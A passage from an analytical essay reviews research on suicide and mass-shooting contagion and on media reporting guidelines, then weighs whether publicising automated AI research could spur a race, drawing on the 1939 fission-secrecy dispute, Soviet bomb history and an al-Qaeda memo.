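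Counting studies is less informative, and the counts conflict. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, found 69 research articles reporting harm, 16 reporting no effect, nine with mixed results and four reporting protection. An earlier review by the sociologist Steven Stack covered 55 studies and found an imitation effect in 36% of the results. These totals depend heavily on which studies a reviewer includes, and they give a tiny study the same weight as a national one. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, noted that the four studies in their review that found no association all dated from before 1990, and suspected that researchers had become keener to report positive results than null ones.

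### One death in several countries

After Robin Williams died in August 2014, researchers in several countries ran similar analyses of the suicides that followed. In the United States, 18,690 people died by suicide between August and December, according to Columbia University's *Suicides Spiked After Death of Robin Williams*, compared with 16,849 expected from the earlier trend. The increase was about 10.9% of the expected number, which is the usual measure. Psychiatric News (2018) gives it as 9.85%, which is the excess as a share of actual deaths. Suicides by the method that the media had reported rose by 32.3%, and those by all other methods rose by 3.1%.

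That difference makes a shared cause a less likely explanation. An economic shock or a bad winter might raise suicides, but it is hard to see why it would raise suicides by one method so much more than the rest, starting in the same month as a celebrity's death by that method. Still, David Fink, one of the researchers, said they could not be certain that the deaths were due to Williams's.

He is cautious partly because the data describe whole populations, not individuals, so nobody knows whether the additional people who died had read or watched anything about Williams. Almost all the studies of deaths have this weakness. Studies of individuals find that such stories can worsen mood and increase suicidal thoughts, especially in people who have had such thoughts before, but these studies typically don't measure deaths.

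Pitman and colleagues repeated the analysis for England and Wales. They expected 1,949 suicides over the same five months and found 2,051, an excess of about 5%. The difference was not statistically significant, so they reported no evidence of an increase. But similar analyses had found rises of roughly 10% in the United States, Canada and Australia.

This is weaker evidence against imitation than it sounds. England and Wales have far fewer suicides than the United States, so random variation can hide a proportionally larger effect. For October, the model's 95% range was 355 to 435 deaths, about 10% either side of the middle, so a rise of the size seen elsewhere could barely have stood out in a single month. October's total of 457 was above the range, but there had been a similar peak the year before. The result is compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

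Pitman and colleagues offer several speculative explanations for the difference, if it is real. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where *Mrs Doubtfire* took 55 cents per person, compared with 84 cents in North America. Middle-aged men may have had better access to help, and the 40–49 age group was the only one with fewer deaths than expected. British journalists may have been more restrained, although their peers criticised them sharply at the time. Coroners may also have recorded some suicides in other ways.

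*The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013) compares total suicides in South Korea in the three weeks before and after the deaths of a much-loved actress in October 2008 and a former president in May 2009. Suicides rose 62% after the actress's death, from 872 to 1,415. After the president's death they rose 5%, from 1,179 to 1,236, which was not statistically significant.

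After adjusting for season, weather and unemployment, the researchers found a raised risk for six weeks after the actress's death and four weeks after the president's. The three largest newspapers had published 905 articles about her and 360 about him. They mostly cherished her memory but were more divided about the president, who had been under investigation for corruption. The amount or tone of coverage might explain why the risk stayed raised for longer after her death, but so might public feeling about the two people, which the newspapers didn't control.

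The raw figures for the president also show why deaths by one method and total deaths should be analyzed separately. Deaths by the reported method increased by 68, but total deaths increased by only 57, so deaths by other methods fell by 11. On these figures, most of the apparent imitation could have been people changing method.

### Why people might imitate

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe three possible ways that reports of suicide lead to imitation. People may identify with the person who died. Repeated coverage may make suicide seem a normal way to deal with difficulties. A report may also make a particular method come to mind more easily for someone already at risk, which the researchers call cognitive availability.

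The larger effect for entertainers is consistent with identification, since audiences often feel they know them. People can identify with someone similar to them, such as a person of the same age and sex, or with someone of higher status whom they admire. The rise in deaths by the reported method is consistent with cognitive availability, but the availability of a method cannot easily explain why total deaths rise too. Normalisation might explain that, though the pooled results do not distinguish it from identification. The mechanisms probably operate together, and researchers cannot tell from death counts alone how much each contributes.

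All three require an audience that includes people who might act. In one American survey, about 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. A news story that affects only a very small fraction of this group can visibly change national statistics, even if it persuades no one who had never considered suicide.

In suicide coverage, detail about the method has the most consistent link with later deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also point to reports that present suicide as inevitable or repeat popular myths about it. The amount of coverage also seems to matter. Phillips found larger rises in suicides after stories that stayed on the front page, as did the 1986 study of teenagers when more television networks carried a story. Reports about people who got through a crisis may be followed by fewer deaths, which researchers call the protective effect.

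Audiences may also react differently to the same coverage. *Are News Reports of Suicide Contagious* examined four months of local news in six American cities in 1993, controlling for many other influences. Local television news was associated with more suicides among people under 25 but, unexpectedly, with fewer among those aged 25 to 44. Newspaper reports were associated with more suicides among young people and people over 44. Some of this may be noise, because splitting a sample by age and type of media is likely to produce an odd result somewhere. But the findings make a uniform response to publicity less plausible.

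### When the story is fiction

Much writing about recursive AI acceleration takes the form of scenarios, so the evidence on fiction is relevant too, though it is much more limited. Members of the same research group published a second meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021). They found 12 studies, six on deaths and six on attempts, but only two of each were good enough for the main results.

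The two studies of deaths gave a combined increase of 18%, with an interval from 9% to 27%. Both were about the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Canada, and counted deaths only among young people. Two of the researchers who wrote the meta-analysis had also led those studies. The result is therefore evidence about one unusual series, which presented seeking help as futile and suggested that a suicide might benefit other people. It provides very little evidence about fiction in general.

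The estimated effect on attempts was a 33% increase, but the interval ran from a 16% decrease to a 109% increase, so the data are compatible with harm, benefit or no effect. The researchers also thought publication bias was likely in the studies of deaths and possible in the studies of attempts.

Older studies point in the same direction but have serious weaknesses. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) looked at four television films and found that suicide attempts by teenagers in the New York area averaged 14 in the two weeks before a broadcast and 22 in the two weeks after. The meta-analysis rated this study at serious risk of bias. Hospital research on an episode of the BBC drama *Casualty* is more informative about individuals. Domaradzki reports that the kind of self-harm shown in the episode increased by 17% in the following week, and that 20% of patients said the programme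 had influenced their decision. These patients had seen the programme, though they may be wrong about what influenced them.

Stack's reviews suggest that true stories have more influence than fictional ones, since studies of real deaths were about four times as likely to report imitation as studies of fictional deaths. That ratio measures how often studies found an effect, not how large it was. It is unclear whether a forecast told as a story, such as *AI 2027*, would count as a true story or a fictional one.

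### Mass shootings and terrorism

Mass killings are rare, so researchers cannot simply compare one month's deaths with another's. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, instead asked whether American attacks cluster in time more than chance would predict. They used 232 killings of four or more people between 2006 and 2013, and a separate list of 188 school shootings. In simplified notation, their model was

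N(t) = N₀(t) + C × Σ P(t − tᵢ)

Here N(t) is the number of attacks expected on day t, and N₀(t) is a background rate taken from a running average, so that long-term trends are not mistaken for contagion. For each earlier attack, on day tᵢ, the sum adds a rise in risk that fades with time. C is the average number of further attacks each attack sets off.

For mass killings with firearms, the best estimate of C, the average number of further incidents each one triggers, was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.56. The raised risk lasted about 13 days on average. For school shootings, C was 0.22. Because both values are well below 1, each burst would die out instead of growing.

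The researchers found no significant contagion in shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these are too common to attract sensational coverage. But the estimate for that group was 0.28, almost the same as for the larger attacks, with a wider interval that included zero. The result is therefore poor evidence that smaller shootings are less contagious.

The model also includes no data about the media. Towers and colleagues inferred a role for national news partly because attacks close together in time were not especially close geographically. Anything else that affects the whole country for a few days would produce the same pattern.

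In 2017 Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek examined the same 232 killings and found no contagion. They compared the number of attacks that came within 14 days of the previous one with the number expected by chance. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (2018) that this test could hardly have detected contagion. Their contagion model predicts extra attacks in the first few days and a relative shortage after about a week, and the two nearly cancel out by day 14. The model puts 71% of attacks inside that window, compared with 69% by chance, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred events. This seems a good answer to the null result, but the case for contagion then rests on a small cluster of attacks in the first few days.

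A better design needs variation in coverage that is unrelated to shootings. Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, used disasters elsewhere in the world. When many people die in a distant earthquake, the evening news has less time for shootings, and the earthquake is unlikely to affect American gunmen in any other way. They studied ABC's main evening bulletin from January 2013 to June 2016 and found that more coverage of shootings led to more mass shootings over the next four to ten days. Murders in general did not rise with coverage, which suggests that it was not making people more violent overall. Mass shootings were also more frequent after anniversaries of the deadliest attacks.

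This addresses shared causes more directly than the timing studies do, though it assumes that distant disasters affect shootings only through the news. Other research has reached different conclusions. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which shootings increased coverage, but coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings. It also cites Dubow and colleagues, who call the population-level evidence mixed but think that publicised attacks serve as models for some individuals. Both could be true, since a few imitators might not change the national rate.

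In *Mediated Terrorism*, Jetter makes a similar case about American television news and Al-Qaeda attacks. Terrorism is harder to interpret as imitation, however, because a group that wants attention benefits directly from coverage. It may attack again because the last attack brought publicity, rather than because anyone copied it.

Case studies can also mislead badly. In 2002 a Texas jury convicted Andrea Yates, who had killed her children while severely mentally ill, after an expert witness testified that a television drama with a similar plot had aired shortly before the killings. Prosecutors suggested that she had copied it. No such episode existed, and an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2005. Mohiyeddini uses the case to argue that resemblance between two acts is weak evidence of influence, partly because people already drawn to an act are more likely to seek out stories about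 it.

Mohiyeddini also draws on the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that offenders get methods from the media more often than motives. Copycat crime is therefore more common in theft and other offences committed for gain, where knowing a technique helps, than in violence that expresses anger or despair.

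## Whether reporting guidelines reduce imitation

If some publicity about suicide leads to more suicides, changing that publicity ought to prevent some of them. Health organisations have written guidelines for journalists on that assumption since the 1980s. The evidence that these guidelines save lives is much weaker than the evidence that some coverage leads to more suicides.

### What the guidelines recommend

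The World Health Organization (WHO) first published advice for journalists on reporting suicide in 2000. The fourth edition, *Preventing suicide* (2023), has 14 recommendations, several of which concern details that a vulnerable reader might copy or identify with. WHO advises journalists to leave out the method, the place, the contents of any suicide note and pictures of the scene, and not to blame a single cause such as a break-up. If an editor decides that the method has to appear, WHO suggests mentioning it once, in general terms, in the middle of the story.

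Other recommendations cover how prominent the story should be. Newspapers should put it on an inside page and keep the word "suicide" out of the headline, and television bulletins should not lead with it. Editors should be wary of repeating the story whenever a new detail emerges. Online, they should switch off or moderate comments and avoid live blogs.

WHO also recommends what journalists should include, mainly where to get help, accurate facts about suicide and accounts of people who got through a crisis. It advises listing only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people, and stating the facts without repeating the myths they correct, since audiences tend to remember the myths. It advises against presenting a survivor as a hero, because readers in crisis may feel that such a recovery is beyond them.

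Canada's national guidelines, *Mindset*, also advise against describing methods or romanticising a death, and they discourage phrases such as "successful suicide". *Good News?* (Whitley and Careau, 2025) describes the guidelines as the joint work of journalists and mental health experts.

WHO accepts that some suicides are newsworthy and encourages journalists to cover prevention without waiting for a death, though it warns that flooding a community with reports of any kind can do harm. Both WHO and the Virginia Department of Health's *Safe Messaging* reject the idea that talking about suicide encourages it. WHO states that open talk "does not lead to someone taking their life", but cites no study at that point. The randomised trials described below provide better support. In them, reading about another person's suicidal crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts on average. Those stories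 all showed a way out of the crisis, so the trials support a narrower claim than WHO's. They also provide little evidence about private conversations, which people usually have in mind when they ask whether it is safe to raise the subject.

### Vienna and the rest of Austria

The best-known test of reporting guidelines took place in Vienna, where subway suicides began rising in 1984 while newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and campaigned for newspapers to follow them. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck report in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* that subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year. A review, *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, gives the numbers as 19 in the first half and 3 in the second, and reports that a 75% fall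 lasted for five years.

Gradual social change is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. But the campaign started when the numbers were unusually high, and such numbers often fall back on their own, although they wouldn't normally then stay low for years. The mechanism is also in some doubt. According to the railway review, clusters of subway suicides were not significantly associated with media reports. *News for life*, a later German study by Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr, points out that the Viennese researchers never systematically analysed the newspapers' content, so the claim that reporting improved depended on the researchers' own impressions. Another review, *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, found no test of reporting guidelines at any other such site.

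WHO adds that Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20%, which makes it less likely that people chose another method or place instead. But subway deaths are only a small part of a city's suicides, so most of that drop must have been in suicides outside the subway, either because better reporting prevented those too or because something else was changing.

Researchers later studied all of Austria with an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether the numbers depart from it once an intervention begins. They estimated that there were 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines (95% interval 13 to 149), mainly in the area where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers.

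The follow-up lasted about 18 years, and other things changed in that time too. For example, Austria reformed its gun laws, and Kapusta, Etzersdorfer and colleagues studied the consequences for suicide in *Firearm legislation reform in the European Union*. The regional pattern partly answers this objection, since a national law should have had some effect everywhere. But regions also differ in gun ownership and health services, so the pattern doesn't rule out other explanations. The Austrian evidence makes it plausible that guidelines prevented some suicides, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

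### Later tests

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. It examined how well reporting followed 13 of WHO's recommendations and found clear improvement on three. After guidelines came out, the share of articles that educated readers with accurate facts rose by 56%, the share that left out the method by 33%, and the share that avoided a simplistic explanation by 16%. The last figure may be too high, because the smaller studies showed suspiciously large effects. Estimates for most of the other recommendations suggested improvement but were imprecise.

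Only three of the studies counted deaths, one in Austria and two in Canada. Together they showed a 3% reduction in suicides, with an interval from a 16% reduction to an 11% increase. Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines cause no harm and probably help. That judgement seems reasonable, but these results don't demonstrate it, because the interval includes an increase in suicides. The three results also differed sharply. The Austrian study found the largest reduction, while some journalists had opposed the Canadian guidelines.

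The researchers suspect that the effect of guidelines depends heavily on how organisations introduce them. In Australia, journalists helped to write the guidelines, and a national project followed up with briefings and visits to newsrooms. Reporting there improved even on recommendations that had little effect elsewhere. But the researchers could not test this explanation, because many studies included no information about efforts to promote the guidelines. Several of the researchers had also worked on studies included in the review.

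Arendt and colleagues could compare newsrooms, which gave them a better chance of separating the effect of guidelines from general trends. In 2019 they offered online training to 63 German newsrooms, and 22 accepted. They coded 4,015 articles published before, during and after the campaign. Across the whole press, stories that gave a method or location fell by roughly half, relative to the existing trend, after each of two rounds of training. But the newsrooms that took the training improved no more than those that declined it. The guidelines may have spread between newsrooms, or the fall may have had nothing to do with the training.

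The trained newsrooms' share of days with an exceptional number of harmful stories did fall, from 4 of 13 before the training to 4 of 19 afterwards. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the researchers used a statistical test meant for paired observations, which these were not.

The study also estimated, very cautiously, that the training had saved 17 lives in a year. This estimate came from comparing German states that had participating local newspapers with states that had none. A second analysis found that the gap between the two groups had widened by about 32 suicides a month, more than twenty times the estimated monthly reduction, so other causes were probably driving the groups apart. For that reason, and because the trained newsrooms had not clearly improved their reporting, the figure of 17 deserves little weight.

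### Stories about coping

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) found the first evidence that media reports can have a protective effect against suicide, in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. They coded 497 articles that Austria's 11 largest newspapers published in the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate in an earlier week, in the region where the newspaper reached more than a tenth of the population. Suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but not attempted it, and to rise after repeated reports of the same death and after articles that spread myths about suicide.

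These findings depend on small numbers, since only 26 articles focused on suicidal thoughts and only 11 repeated myths. Articles from the same week and region also share a death count, so there were far fewer than 497 independent observations. The researchers tested more than 40 features of the articles and found eleven that looked important, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

Some of the results don't fit the guidelines. Suicides had no significant link with articles that included photographs, the person's name, the location or an explicit headline. Front-page placement showed no significant link either, although only 16 articles had it. Suicide rates were slightly higher after articles that gave contact details for a support service. These details appeared mostly in articles built around expert opinion, and the researchers thought such articles also tended to contain sensational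 material. Editors might also be more likely to print a helpline number when suicide is already in the news. Either explanation could account for the higher rates without the number causing them, but the study provides no evidence that printing it helped.

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems because random assignment rules out most other explanations. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical trial. The researchers randomly assigned 172 patients, nearly all of them in hospital, to read either an article about someone who had overcome a suicidal crisis or an unrelated article, and measured suicidal thoughts before, just after and a week later. According to WHO, a meta-analysis of trials of such stories found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable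 people. This is the strongest evidence that a story can protect people. However, the trials measure suicidal thoughts by questionnaire, and fewer suicidal thoughts do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

The most striking evidence on deaths comes from a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic about a caller who wants to die and finds a reason to live. Its title was the telephone number of the national suicide helpline. In the medical journal BMJ, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) analysed 34 days of intense public attention to the song, after its release and two televised performances. The helpline received 9,915 (6.9%) more calls than expected over those days, and there were 245 (5.5%) fewer suicides than expected, with a confidence interval of 36 to 453 fewer.

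The rise in calls is convincing, but the fall in suicides is less so. None of the three events had a significant effect on suicides when analysed alone. Adding two smaller bursts of attention to the analysis removed the combined link with suicides but not the link with calls. More calls are not necessarily a good sign, because calls also rise after celebrity suicides. Here they rose without any sign of extra deaths, which at least suggests that a very popular song about wanting to die did no detectable harm.

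The protective effect may also be hard to produce on a large scale. About 3% of the articles in the German study were stories of coping, and the training did not increase them. On Twitter, more than 15 times as many people posted about *13 Reasons Why* as about Logic's song.

### Compliance and social media

Guidelines are usually voluntary, and journalists follow them unevenly. Utterson, Daoud and Dutta (2017), in *Online media reporting of suicides*, checked a month of British online coverage against the guidelines of the Samaritans, a mental health charity, and found that 199 of 229 articles broke at least one rule. This figure makes compliance look worse than it is, because the list of rules is long and an article only had to break one to be counted. Still, the most common failures were serious: leaving out information about support, giving too much detail about the method, and speculating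 about what had triggered the death.

*Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* found a similar problem in 63 American articles. The articles largely used the recommended vocabulary, which has almost no evidence behind it. None called the death a "successful" suicide, and 71% avoided the verb "commit". But 46% described the method, the detail most consistently linked to later deaths, and only 11% told readers where to find help.

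Social media makes compliance harder still, since guidelines were designed for newsrooms, where an editor can remove a detail before anyone reads it. WHO acknowledges that online information spreads quickly and is hard to control, and that research on its effects is very limited. Organisations now advise people who post online as well as the press. For example, Harvard's Center for Health Communication has a *Creator resource* for content creators, last updated in March 2026. WHO also mentions some evidence that people share helpful material more often than sensational material, so wider access to publishing could also help.

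### How much support each recommendation has

Much of the advice comes from expert consensus. *Best Practices and Recommendations for Reporting on Suicide*, from the American charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education (SAVE), says its recommendations draw on more than 50 studies of contagion. Such studies can show that coverage sometimes does harm without showing that each recommendation prevents that harm.

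Mishara and Dargis compared 24 sets of guidelines in *Systematic comparison of recommendations for safe messaging about suicide in public communications* and found no recommendation that appeared in all of them. Some guidelines recommended the phrase "suicide attempt" and others advised against it. They also read 44 research papers, none of which provided data that could support or refute any recommendation. Their review concerned public information campaigns, so it does not overturn the evidence on news reporting, but it is a reason for caution about applying newsroom rules to other kinds of public explanation.

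In the table below, advice is "well supported" if researchers have repeatedly found more suicides after coverage with the feature it warns against, even if no one has shown how many lives the advice saves.

| Support | Recommendation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Leave out the method | Deaths by a reported method rise more than other suicides, and guidelines do get more journalists to omit it |
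| Well supported | Take special care with celebrity deaths, and avoid repeated coverage | Many studies find rises after celebrity deaths, and larger ones after heavier coverage |
| Weakly supported | Tell stories about coping | Good trial evidence on suicidal thoughts, but uncertain evidence on deaths |
| Weakly supported | Say where to get help | Logic's song increased calls, but the 2010 Austrian study found no benefit from printing contact details |
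| Weakly supported | Avoid front pages, pictures and explicit headlines | WHO cites a study that found these features in coverage preceding clusters of youth suicides, but the 2010 Austrian study found no link |
| Weakly supported | Leave out the location, and don't repeat myths | Mostly the experience of Vienna for locations, and a few observational studies for myths |
| Conventional | Say "died by suicide", avoid single causes, and take care when interviewing bereaved people | Little direct evidence on imitation, though stigma, accuracy and privacy are separate reasons to follow the advice |

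## Whether the findings carry over to companies and states

The figures from suicide research can't simply transfer to AI, because a person in crisis has little in common with a company planning its next data centre. Some features of the two situations may still match, so the table below compares suicide and mass shootings with automated AI research feature by feature.

| Feature | Suicide and mass shootings | Automated AI research | Effect on the comparison |
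|---|---|---|---|
| Who is susceptible | Individuals already at risk, usually acting alone | Developers, investors and officials, who mostly decide in groups | Weakens it |
| How many they are | Millions for suicide, very few for mass shootings | A handful of frontier developers, and perhaps dozens of other organisations rich enough to try | Weakens it for suicide, but strengthens it somewhat for shootings |
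| What they already know | Everyone knows the act exists, and a report brings it or a method to mind | Leading developers know the feedback loop well, but many officials and investors may not | Strengthens it, except for leading developers |
| What resources the act needs | Few | Data centres, scarce chips and expert staff | Weakens it |
| How long it takes | Deaths rise within days or weeks of a report | Years of preparation, and three months or more for a single frontier training run | Weakens it |
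| Whether actors respond to rivals | Rarely in any competitive sense | Companies and states watch each other closely | Weakens it, because publicity could do more harm |
| Whether the audience can stop the act | Relatives and doctors sometimes can, but most readers can't | Voters and governments could restrict or ban it | Weakens it, because publicity could do more good |

Most of these differences weaken the comparison, but not all of them make publicity safer. Cost and time do, because nobody can build a frontier AI system on impulse in the two weeks after reading an article. That leaves time for second thoughts and for other people to step in. The same delay makes any effect very hard to measure. Phillips could compare deaths from month to month, but there is no monthly count of decisions to automate AI research.

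Rivalry makes publicity more dangerous because two rivals can keep reacting to each other for decades, whereas every burst in the mass-shooting model died out. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes how closely Soviet leaders followed the American hydrogen bomb. A spy's reports, President Truman's decision in 1950 to go ahead and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 each made the Soviet effort more urgent. American advocates of the hydrogen bomb won the argument in 1950 partly by suggesting that the Soviet Union might be ahead, although the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until a test in August 1953.

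The effect that carries over best is reminding people of something they already know. Reports of suicide seem to lead to more suicides largely by bringing a familiar act to mind, and an explanation of recursive self-improvement could similarly remind an official of an idea they had heard of and ignored. Surette's finding that copycat crime is more common when offenders hope for gain is also relevant, since AI companies hope for gain too. But there is no equivalent figure for companies and states to the 13% rise in suicides after celebrity suicides.

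Historical cases of publicity about a route to a new capability are a closer match, but historians remember them because something happened afterwards. These cases can therefore show that publicity sometimes matters, but not how often people read a warning and did nothing.

### Szilard and the 1939 publications

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. In a chain reaction, particles called neutrons split an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. By 1935 he wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected many people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists found the idea alien and, because he had patented his work, suspected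 him of wanting money.

In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart pieced together what happened next from interviews and the participants' private papers. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that physicists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real.

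On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled urging that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the danger turned out to be real. The letter was more tentative, and mainly explained a cable that he might send later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear laboratory was probably studying fission, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

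Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing independently. German troops had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and after a long argument Fermi agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that it would work, but a week after the cable Joliot replied that he would publish.

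*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Smyth's official American history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal by Joliot's group to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several reasons. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had announced the French result first, so the French thought the secret was already out. They also believed in open science, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were promoting. They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. And if others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. Of the people in these cases, Joliot's group had motives most like those of an AI company.

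On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the war office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The German army's uranium research group first met on 16 September, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

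If Joliot had agreed to stay silent, the news might have been delayed by some months. Physicists assumed that laboratories everywhere were doing the crucial experiment, but only those in Paris and at Columbia were. The delay seems very unlikely to have prevented the programmes. The discovery of fission was already public, Fermi had told a reporter in February that a chain reaction was possible, and the outbreak of war in September gave every great power a reason to investigate. On this rival reading, physicists would have written to their governments sooner or later, and the French paper affected only when they did so.

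Szilard wanted to choose who heard the explanation rather than keep it from everyone. Smyth credits the same small group of foreign-born physicists with the early push for both secrecy and American government support. Szilard enlisted Albert Einstein to help get Washington's attention. This led to an official uranium committee, and the government eventually built the bomb.

A similar plan worked a year later. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result without realising how much it would help someone building a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and proposed that a committee review papers on fission before publication. Authors would keep their credit, because Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all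 American publication on fission, without any government involvement. The main change since the year before was the war. France was collapsing as Breit wrote, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

Withholding at least one result may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a student had found that a common material was suitable for a reactor, and Columbia's physics administrator persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on the material, and relied on a rare substitute that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, blame the German failure mainly on wrong priorities and poor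 organisation. Even so, withholding this one result looks more useful than the 1939 attempt to hide a possibility that newspapers were already discussing.

### The silence that Flyorov noticed

Breit's censorship had the side effect of alerting a Soviet physicist to military work on fission. Georgy Flyorov, a young scientist who had made an important discovery about fission in 1940, was serving as an air force lieutenant when he looked for new foreign papers on it and found that they had stopped. He concluded, correctly, that the work had become secret because it had become military. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The encyclopedia biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes this letter as one of a series he sent to scientists and government leaders.

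American censorship of fission papers began only in the summer of 1940, and Breit's committee let through those it considered harmless. The silence was therefore a little shorter and less complete than in popular retellings. The Linda Hall Library's version, for example, says that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. Even so, the silence was obvious to a specialist who went looking.

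According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flyorov had already tried to persuade colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research before he noticed the missing papers, which made him more determined. Another Soviet physicist had reached a similar conclusion from published papers. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged military use of atomic energy and began with recent research, most of it published abroad. Soviet physicists therefore used both publication and its absence to argue for nuclear work.

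The main rival explanation for the Soviet programme is espionage. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits secret reports about British and American work with arousing the Kremlin's interest. The reports began arriving in autumn 1941 and included a British committee's finding that a bomb was feasible. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, material from the British spy John Cairncross, and later from someone inside the British project, reduced his doubts. Stalin consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence, and in September 1942 the government ordered the work to resume.

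Russians have argued bitterly about how much credit for the Soviet bomb belongs to the scientists and how much to the spies. Holloway thinks the argument is partly about whether Russia can catch up with the West only by borrowing or stealing. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet project, estimate that intelligence saved about a year. Nobody seems to have shown that Flyorov's letter changed the decision, and the review of Holloway's book leaves the matter open. If American journals had kept printing harmless papers, the programme would probably have started at about the same time.

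The Soviet atomic project also started small, with about 100 people in its main laboratory in 1944, including support staff. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin made the project a top priority only after the destruction of Hiroshima. Within a few years, hundreds of thousands of people were working on it. Letters and spies' reports had not persuaded him to spend on that scale, but a working bomb did. If AI follows the same pattern, an AI system that visibly speeds up research will do more to start a race than any essay predicting one.

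### The al-Qaeda memorandum

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee about a book on biological weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them", since its enemies kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. The group began a small programme the following month.

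René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009). It came from a computer that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul. The seller said the computer had been stolen from the military chief's office. The evidence is unusually direct because someone inside the organisation was privately explaining what had caught his interest. But he was also trying to persuade a colleague to find a specialist, so he had reason to stress how much the enemy feared these weapons.

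It is less certain which warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest a television appearance in November 1997, when the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax it would take to kill half of Washington. The passage they quote doesn't mention Cohen. A photograph of him with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan, but that would not show when anyone first saw it or what they did as a result.

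George Tenet, the former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programmes to a longstanding ambition that the group's leaders regarded as an obligation. That view is well supported, since the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, the year before the memorandum.

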